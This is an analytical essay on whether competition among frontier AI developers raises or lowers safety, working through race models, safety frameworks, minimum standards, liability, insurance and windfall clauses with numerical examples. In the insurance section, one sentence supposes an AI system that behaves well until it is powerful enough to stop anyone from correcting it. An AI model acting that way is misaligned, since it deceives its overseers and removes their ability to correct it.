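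Safety frameworks are harder to judge. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. A framework is easy to see and easy to write, so it meets the first three conditions well. The fourth is a problem because a company can adopt a framework that promises very little. The Midas Project objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies both write the standards and check their own compliance, and it calls the standards largely inadequate.

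A sincere safety framework can also pressure people to underestimate danger. Anthropic's old policy implied that it would have to pause or slow down if a model became dangerous enough and its protections were not ready. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that its models had not reached that point. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a rival that copied the policy would have faced the same pressure, perhaps with fewer people inclined to resist it.

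A safety practice can spread quickly between AI developers and soon weaken, as happened with promises to admit outside evaluators. Amodei offered evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mowshowitz called both commitments excellent, but later wrote that the companies were giving evaluators less than the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

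The most expensive precautions fail the third condition. Anthropic's review cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that no one can currently protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, so no leader can set that example. Slowing down is possible but costly. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its first model for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race, but the race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

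Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. Gan is slightly more hopeful. If one developer in his model adopts the slow pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down too, but only part of the way.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic promises in its own policy to make a significant effort to match a rival's better protections, provided it can do so at a similar cost. They welcome this as support for a race to the top, and it is a sensible promise for a company that fears falling behind. The cost condition also suggests that the race to the top mainly spreads precautions that take little money or time. The strategy could achieve a great deal if such precautions can remove most of the risk of catastrophe, but it will probably achieve much less if preventing a catastrophe requires long delays.

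### The developers that do not follow

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that competition can push companies to be safer, but he objects that it does not ensure that every company is safe enough. He calls this the adoption problem. Meta, for example, published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Anthropic now earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so at the present pace a company could replace its best model two or three times before a slow rival caught up on safety.

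Outside grading also suggests that a careful leader influences its rivals unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and used more varied outside testers. A race to the top should produce this kind of overtaking. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute described it as getting worse. One careless developer could cause a catastrophe, so improvement at OpenAI does not make up for decline at xAI.

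Defenders of the race to the top can fairly answer that nobody at Anthropic has presented it as a complete solution. Amodei now wants legislation as well. Karnofsky argues that voluntary practices help bring about legislation, because lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Anthropic says the early frameworks, including its own, helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. If so, the careful leader does eventually affect the laggards, but through laws that compel them. Karnofsky also admits that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause under certain conditions.

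### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz objects that by building more powerful models, Anthropic encourages its rivals to build them too, even as it encourages them to adopt better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for the systems these companies are trying to build. If he is right, the strategy brings dangerous systems closer in return for precautions that won't control them.

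Amodei replies that AI developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes the risks can be made that small, or how he would discover that he was wrong. The second objection is hard to answer while Anthropic's own tests leave it unsure how dangerous its models are. But Mowshowitz's conclusion depends on his view of the technical problem. Someone who thinks current methods are nearly good enough could accept everything else he says and still want Anthropic to carry on.

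Amodei and Mowshowitz are closer on whether Anthropic needs to be in front. Amodei concedes a "real tension" because the leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but also speeds up the field by leading. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, and there is some historical evidence for this. Anthropic's best-known success, the spread of safety frameworks, began in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of it commercially. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic sometimes follows its rivals when they "do something great".

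A company can presumably fall too far behind for this to work. A firm with weak models and few customers cannot show that safety is compatible with success, and researchers are unlikely to turn down OpenAI to join it. But Anthropic could give up much of its lead before reaching that point.

### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

Some critics think that Anthropic's founders did more than anyone to start the race. At OpenAI, Amodei helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. He and several future colleagues also published research on scaling laws, the regular way models improve as developers add computing power and data. Every competitor learned from this research that larger models were worth the money. Some of the same people had helped to invent a way of training models on human feedback. They did so partly as safety research, but the method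 later made chatbots good enough to sell.

The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. Amodei's account makes that harder to believe. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group was among the first to see how well scaling would work, and that he could not overemphasise how unlikely the idea had seemed. The critics add that Google invented the transformer, the design on which GPT was based, but did not invest heavily in very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed it.

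Other defenders accept that the founders sped things up but think this did less harm than it seems. Chips improve every year, so if the boom had started later, progress might have been faster, and researchers would have had less time to study weak models before strong ones arrived. Critics respond that the boom itself drew vast investment into better chips. Defenders also fear that if everyone who worried about AI refused to build it, the work would fall to people who did not worry. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei gave another reason for staying at the frontier. He called the nature of the dangers "an empirical question" and argued that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems.

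Much of this dispute concerns OpenAI before Anthropic existed. The effect of one more strong company joining the contest matters more for the race to the top. Gan calculated this effect for the period after AI can automate the engineering of AI systems but before it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Developers in the race | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
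|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With more rivals, each developer can win the prize from more companies by going faster, and it counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. Gan also calculated that if all three developers devoted 25% of their computing power to safety research instead of 5%, they would race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. That is almost exactly the risk with two developers who each devote 5%. So in this model, a third company that joined the race would have to get all three to devote five times as large a share to safety just to cancel out the effect of its arrival.

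These figures are not estimates of what Anthropic has done. The 75% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on how much the prize rewards speed. The calculations in the table also divide a fixed amount of danger among the developers, however many there are. When Gan instead let each new developer add its own danger, the companies did not always race harder as more joined, though the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders and investors might also have strengthened some other competitor. Still, the model suggests that rivals' behaviour may have to improve a lot to outweigh the extra competition.

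A new model can also lead rivals to release theirs sooner. Suppose OpenAI launches a model three months early to compete with a new version of Claude. It has to take those months from training, safety testing or other product work. If it cuts training too much, its model will not beat Claude, so safety testing is an obvious place to save time. People argued about this when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024. Some thought OpenAI was unlikely to change its plans, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had led OpenAI to spend more on safety. Outsiders could not settle the argument because only people inside OpenAI knew why it chose its release dates.

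### Checking Anthropic's account

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record shows the strategy works, and says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation for care, so it benefits when people believe that it makes the whole industry safer. But its review of its own policy is more credible than most company statements because it lists failures as well as successes. Amodei was less careful when he told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's first framework. The review names only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having moved that quickly.

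Anthropic was also not the only source of the idea. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Karnofsky, who did not yet work for Anthropic, helped METR develop and pitch it. METR may have partly persuaded OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or they may have had reasons of their own. Anthropic's example could still have mattered a lot, since a policy is easier to adopt once a competitor has tried it.

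Records from inside the rival companies would be the best evidence. If OpenAI or Google changed a policy after losing recruits over it, somebody there probably wrote down why. Without such records, an independent researcher could ask job candidates anonymously, before they had chosen an employer, how much they cared about particular safety practices. The candidates would then have no reason to give answers meant to please Anthropic. Researchers could also compare the practices that Anthropic publicised with similar ones that it kept quiet about, to see whether the publicised ones spread faster. They could then test whether the copies protect people as well as the originals.

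The evidence would have to cover Anthropic's retreats as well. In the February 2026 revision, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If rivals copy Anthropic's retreats as readily as its precautions, Amodei is right that a leading company influences the others, but that influence will improve safety only while the leader can remain careful.

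## The view that a race to be first pushes safety down

A leading company can stay careful only while competition from its rivals allows it to. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that people in the industry think the race for supremacy may be incompatible with safety. They could be right even if nobody involved is reckless. In simple mathematical models of races, competitors often cut safety even though all of them fear a disaster. These models help identify the conditions under which competition makes people careless, but they can't be used to determine how dangerous AI is.

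*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the best-known model of such a race. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later researchers have tested the model by changing its assumptions.

### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It would lose to a less capable team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.4.

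The winner then turns on its AI. If its safety level is 0.4, the AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The losers never finish, so their precautions make no difference. Each team gets:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works;
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 means it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

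### How the runner-up limits the leader

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the runner-up has to choose a level slightly below s − Δ. The runner-up therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e) × s.
- If it overtakes, it expects almost s − Δ.

Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants its own AI to be as safe as possible, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

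With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. For example, if the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.9, for an expected utility of almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. When the leader's level is 0.2, the runner-up expects 0.1 either way, so it no longer gains by overtaking.

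With the same gap and an enmity of 0.1, the formula gives 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the leader takes every precaution. The runner-up could still overtake it, but would expect to get no more by doing so than the 0.9 it gets by losing.

The race makes both teams worse off. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects 0.2 and the runner-up 0.1. Under an unbreakable agreement to take every precaution, the same team would win, but the leader would receive 1 and the runner-up 0.5, five times what each expects from the race.

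### More rivals, more enmity and more information

The other results depend on how widely capabilities vary. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so if µ is 5, the most capable team usually wins and a team gains little by skipping precautions. If µ is 1 or less, a weak team can often win by taking risks. A higher µ and lower enmity each reduce the danger in every version of the model.

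The effects of extra teams and information are less simple. The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when enmity is 0.5.

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

When all teams know their own and each other's capabilities, adding teams always increases the danger, because the leader usually has a closer rival. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and µ is the range of capability. The gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

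When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all the teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that is above 1. Adding teams again lowers safety, unless µ is large enough for every team to take full precautions.

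The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. A weak team then takes risks because it is probably behind. When µ is large, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is weak, so the danger falls, from 3% to 1% in the table.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could make the race more dangerous. In their model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If teams already know their own capability and enmity is at its maximum, making all capabilities public never makes the race safer. With less enmity and a small µ, it can, as the first two rows of the table show.

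They advised reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The leaders of today's AI companies don't seem close to this. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to describe strong rivalries between Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. According to Cowen, each believes that the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. Cowen also thinks each sincerely believes that the world would be best off if his own company won. In the model, a founder who wants to protect humanity from an untrustworthy rival has high enmity, and cuts safety just as much as one who merely hates to lose.

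### Why the pressure is greatest between equals

Competitive pressure is how much a little extra effort raises a competitor's chance of winning. If a lottery decided the winner, extra effort would not raise anyone's chance, so nobody would gain by cutting safety.

The 2013 model is the most extreme case, because the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If two teams with any enmity between them are exactly level, the gap is zero and so is the leader's safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states, so that a higher score improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness.

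Suppose some extra speed raises a competitor's odds of winning by a tenth. In a level race, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. A competitor with a 90% chance gains 0.8 points, one with a 99% chance gains less than 0.1, and one with a 10% chance gains 0.9. Extra speed therefore helps most when rivals are level, and much less when one of them is far ahead.

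Even level rivals may take full precautions if luck matters enough. Let m stand for decisiveness. In a level race, cutting safety slightly raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the cut, and winning rather than losing is worth e × s. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. The payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model balance at a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, this gives:

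| Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two level rivals |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 0.1 |

The pessimists' case therefore depends heavily on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races were usually more dangerous. When they assumed that the loser could also cause a disaster, they found that the danger grew as the loser's precautions mattered more. This makes an AI race more dangerous, because even a company in fourth place could release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

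A close race is not always the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wide gap between competitors reduces the risk if enmity is low but increases it if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, found that a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if it is weak or the rivalry is moderate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), evenly matched firms may also pause together while their models are only slightly ahead of safety research.

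### How extra firms change the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), is the most direct recent study of market structure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. They assume that being first to build it would be enormously valuable and that building it unsafely could destroy everyone. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes that catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

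In the model's first case, the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms. Each firm then spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out will still suffer if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

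To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the winner gains 100 and doom costs every firm 100, including firms that stayed out. Four firms are already racing, with a 60% chance of doom. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 to the winner. A fifth firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −60. Suppose joining would give it a one-in-five chance of the prize but raise the chance of doom to 65%.

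- The firm's expected share of the prize is 0.35 × 0.2 × 100 = 7.
- Its expected loss from doom is 0.65 × 100 = 65.

The developer expects a payoff of −58 if it joins, slightly better than −60 if it stays out, so it joins a race it would have preferred nobody to start. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions of dollars to build it.

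The policy findings also depend on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to spend on precautions. Above the critical number of firms, they make doom more likely. A government that limited access to computing power could therefore reduce the danger if there were many firms, but increase it if there were few. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

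Some of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results support the race to the top. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so rivals may hesitate to rely on the next such promise. The researchers also think firms may have selfish reasons to support regulation, because rules for everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up.

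### Why two firms might be worse than five

A year earlier, one of those economists, Polborn (2025), had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* found that two was the worst number, that a single developer would be safer, and that adding competitors beyond two made developers less reckless.

In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but a catastrophe follows if anyone passes an unknown threshold. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. A player more careful than its rivals therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally careless.

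As the number of players grows, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat all the others, so each player gains less by taking risks. Each player's loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, because it dies regardless of how many others die. In one of Polborn's examples, the contest strongly favours the strongest technology, and the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. His formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If the contest favours the strongest technology a tenth as much, the chance with two players is 7%.

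These are best cases. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium in the same game, because no player gains by holding back alone. The most reckless player, the one that values winning most, determines how careful the others can be. If the prize is decisive enough, even players who value it very little will drop every restriction.

The disagreement comes from the assumptions. In Polborn's model, players don't have to divide a fixed amount of resources, and adding one creates no extra danger unless it is more reckless than the rest. In reality, a new frontier developer brings its own staff, models and chance of making a mistake. Gan's results on extra developers also depend on whether each newcomer adds danger of its own. So it is hard to predict whether a merger that cut the number of leading American companies from three to two would make those two more careful.

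Reducing the number of western AGI projects to one would end the race inside the United States, but probably not the race with China. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an online essay, leaves open how China would respond. It also asks whether races to the top on safety do more good than races to the bottom do harm, since a single project would end both.

### Whether one winner takes nearly all

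In the pessimistic models, the winner gets something that the losers can't share. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the strongest version of this claim in 2024, when he argued that a country only months behind on AGI might be left behind permanently (quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*).

The race is safer when losing is less bad. In the 2013 model, a smaller difference between winning and losing means a lower e, and a leader who is ahead by 0.1 takes every precaution once e falls to 0.1. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

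Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied the advantage of being first in more detail. They give several reasons an early lead in AI might last. Users' questions and corrections help improve the model, a company with a better model can use it to develop the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it expensive to switch.

In one model, two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it for longer. If the first to release gains a large enough share of the market, both may release too early, even though they would earn more together by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one product turns out to be safe, the other probably will too. Each firm therefore expects a serious competitor and wants to win customers first.

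If the first-mover advantage is small relative to the danger, useful products can instead arrive late, because each firm waits for the other to release its product and reveal whether it is safe. This result gives little reassurance about catastrophes, because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A company can learn from a rival's faulty chatbot in this way, but it could not learn from a rival's product that caused human extinction.

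Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the market for AI products won't have a permanent winner. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though OpenAI had more users, an earlier start and a famous product. The market could still become more concentrated. The think tank CNAS (2026) considered it very uncertain how the market would develop, including how much of it might go to cheap models that are merely good enough.

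A close race doesn't necessarily make developers more careful. It suggests that the loser of one round can recover, which lowers e, but it also means that the gap, Δ, is small. The leader's safety in the 2013 model is Δ/e, so halving both leaves safety unchanged. Cowen would like all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to roughly tie for first place in a competitive market. A tie would keep any of them from dominating the others, but if their founders distrust one another as much as he describes, the 2013 model predicts very little safety.

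Sales figures are also poor evidence about the strategic advantage of being first. If AI systems start to design their own successors, a lead of a few months might grow quickly, although it has not done so in the market so far. The doubts that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised about domination will slow the race only if the people running the companies share them.

### Whether safety slows development

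Every precaution in the 2013 model slows a team down. In practice some don't, because they also make the product better. Suppose only precautions above 0.5 on the safety scale reduce a team's score. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can now reach a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2, by taking every precaution up to 0.5 and using its lead of 0.1 to take more. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%.

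The improvement is large, but the leader still gives up four-fifths of the precautions that would slow it down. Competition may therefore produce models that are much safer than they would be without any safety work, but that lack the precautions that take longest. If catastrophes mostly come from faults that slow, expensive research would have found, the half of precautions that don't slow development won't help much.

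A developer can also expand safety research without slowing capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examined where a company should find the extra computing power. If the company takes it from customers rather than from capability research, its capabilities arrive on the same dates. In his main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the period of fastest progress reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research.

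This strongly challenges the idea that a developer must give up its place in the race to be safe. But customers would get less service in the meantime, and in Gan's model a regulator decides how much service they can lose. A company acting alone would have to turn away business that its rivals would take, and that business helps to pay for the next model. The method also works only for research that needs computing power. Extra chips would not shorten a study that watches how a finished model behaves over several months.

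### Whether developers know where their rivals stand

The formula Δ/e assumes that everyone can see the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when capabilities are made public, competitors that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while those that discover they are close cut it sharply. If a small lead almost guarantees victory, the second effect is larger, and public information makes the race more dangerous than if each side knows only its own capability, as Armstrong and colleagues had found for many cases. Public information makes the race safer when luck plays a larger part.

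Ignorance of rivals' capabilities can also be more dangerous in practice than in the 2013 model, because the model's teams know the true range of capabilities, while real competitors may badly overestimate each other. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government went ahead partly because it didn't know how far Germany had progressed. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

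AI developers can compare their own models with a rival's released ones, but they can't test the model the rival is still training, which matters most for the race. If the released models seem equally good and a company suspects its rival has made a secret breakthrough, both the close race and the suspicion give it reason to hurry.

Publishing capabilities is different from letting rivals inspect one another's precautions. In a stag hunt, a company that sees its rival taking precautions has a reason to take them too. In the 2013 model, the runner-up can work out exactly how careful the leader is and uses this to decide whether to overtake it.

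## The view that competition serves safety only under rules that bind everyone

A runner-up can take advantage of a leader's precautions, so people who want binding rules conclude that developers cannot end a dangerous race by acting individually. They think a government, an insurer or a contract has to change the race for all of them. How well this works depends on which part of the race changes.

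### A reward for killing nobody

The most direct idea is to pay developers for keeping people alive. A government could promise a large sum to every developer whose systems kill nobody for ten years, so that safety would earn money just as speed does.

After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be nobody to pay the careful developers or to refuse the careless one. A developer would also lose the reward if a rival's mistake caused the catastrophe. If it thought its rivals had a 50% chance of causing one, the promised reward would be worth half as much to it. Yearly payments would not solve this, because a careless developer could collect and spend several before the catastrophe.

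A clean record is also poor evidence of care. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The careless developer has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careful one has a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰). If someone first thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful, ten clean years should raise their estimate that it is careful to only 54%. Reaching 90% would take about 145 clean years.

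Most careless developers would therefore collect the reward. Being careful raises a developer's chance of getting it by about 13 percentage points, so a developer interested only in money would spend an extra $1 billion on safety only if the reward were at least about $7.5 billion.

Meanwhile, the prize for being first would be as large as before. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a prize worth 100, a firm gained 9 by skipping tests, which raised the danger by one percentage point. Skipping them would therefore raise the chance of losing a safety reward by only one percentage point. The reward would have to be worth more than 900 to each firm, nine times the prize, to outweigh that gain.

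A fund could instead reward careful conduct, which an inspector might observe before anything goes wrong. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues modelled a race in which two developers choose in each round whether to take precautions. Suppose a round brings in 30 and precautions cost each careful developer 3. Two careful developers get 12 each after paying for precautions, and two careless ones get 15 each. If only one is careless and it moves twice as fast as its rival, it gets 20 and the careful rival gets 7 after paying for precautions.

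A developer gains 8 in the round by being careless, whatever its rival does. Paying developers more than 8 for each careful round, or fining them more than 8 for each careless one, would make care the better choice. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that Han's group found that both methods reduce risk under some conditions, but that only fines can go too far and suppress useful innovation. Both methods fail if the inspector cannot tell care from carelessness.

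### Minimum standards

A minimum standard stops every competitor from going below a set level of care. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the runner-up would overtake it by taking less care. If the law forbids levels below 0.6, the runner-up can go no lower than that, and the leader can use its gap to go up to 0.7. The chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 30%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the runner-up's rises from 0.1 to 0.35.

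A badly placed standard can reduce safety. A frontier developer often sells its model to a specialist, such as a firm that turns it into hospital software, and either firm can spend money to make the product safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled rules that apply to one of the two firms or to both. In a version with made-up numbers, each unit of safety adds 4 to revenue, the firms share the revenue equally, and adding x units costs a firm x².

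- Without a rule, each firm adds 1 unit. The product's safety is 2 and each firm earns 3.
- If the law requires only the specialist to bring the product up to 1.6, the developer adds nothing and leaves the specialist to do all the work. Safety falls to 1.6. The developer earns 3.2 and the specialist 0.64.
- If the developer must add at least 1.1 units and the specialist must bring the total to 2.4, safety rises to 2.4. The developer earns 3.59 and the specialist 3.11.

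The weak rule makes the product less safe than no rule at all, while the stronger pair of rules makes it safer and both firms richer. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules on specialists backfired in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would have spent something on safety without the rules. This counts against proposals to regulate the uses of AI but not the companies that build the models.

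The calculation assumes that buyers pay for safety and that a regulator can measure it. If buyers won't pay to prevent a catastrophe, developers will do just enough to pass the regulator's tests, and the public's safety will depend on how good those tests are.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money when a court orders a firm to pay for harm. Insurers can also inspect developers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and fund safety research. But an insured firm loses less in an accident, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Whether insurance makes people safer depends on which effect is larger.

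Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that insurance could help a lot with catastrophes that harm outsiders, but much less with ordinary product faults, where customers and courts already give firms a reason to be careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper. He expects little improvement without a law, partly because ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

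His preferred law would make the few leading developers insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would also stop developers from using insurers they own individually. Insurers that compete for customers sometimes charge too little for risk, so having a single insurer would avoid a second race to the bottom. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to watch the other developers.

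The amount of insurance available limits what any of this can achieve. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. In 2025 he thought a bill that size could plausibly bankrupt several AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could probably pay. But if a court awarded $10 million for each death, $20 billion would cover 2,000 deaths, and a disaster that killed 500 times as many people, a million, would cost the insurer no more.

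Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but argues that large disasters may have similar causes to existential ones, so an insurer that prevents large disasters will also prevent some existential ones. This is plausible for a leaked model that helps someone make a pathogen, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop anyone from correcting it.

Because a developer could not pay for the largest disasters afterwards, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $1 billion, so the court would charge the developer an extra $1 billion while it still existed and could pay.

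Trout objected in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that such damages would be unprecedented, might violate the American constitution, and would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. A jury that put the chance at one in a million would award $10 million instead of $1 billion. He preferred that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. For extinction the fee would be a tax, since the government could not pay out either, but it could spend the money on safety. The fee would improve behaviour only if officials could estimate the risk well enough to charge careful developers less.

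Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended a similar system for AI. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, whether or not anyone could prove it was at fault, and would have to carry insurance. He wrote that this was "not a substitute for regulation".

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away much of any extremely large profit they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues to see whether it would also make the race safer.

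If the winner gives most of its profit to causes that all the competitors value, the loser has less to regret, so enmity falls. Let τ be the share of profit the winner gives away, and let d be the fraction by which a firm values a donated dollar less than one it keeps, so that when d is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the firm. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The table shows the results for a race with a gap of 0.1, an enmity of 0.5 and a d of 0.2.

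| Share given away | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 83% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

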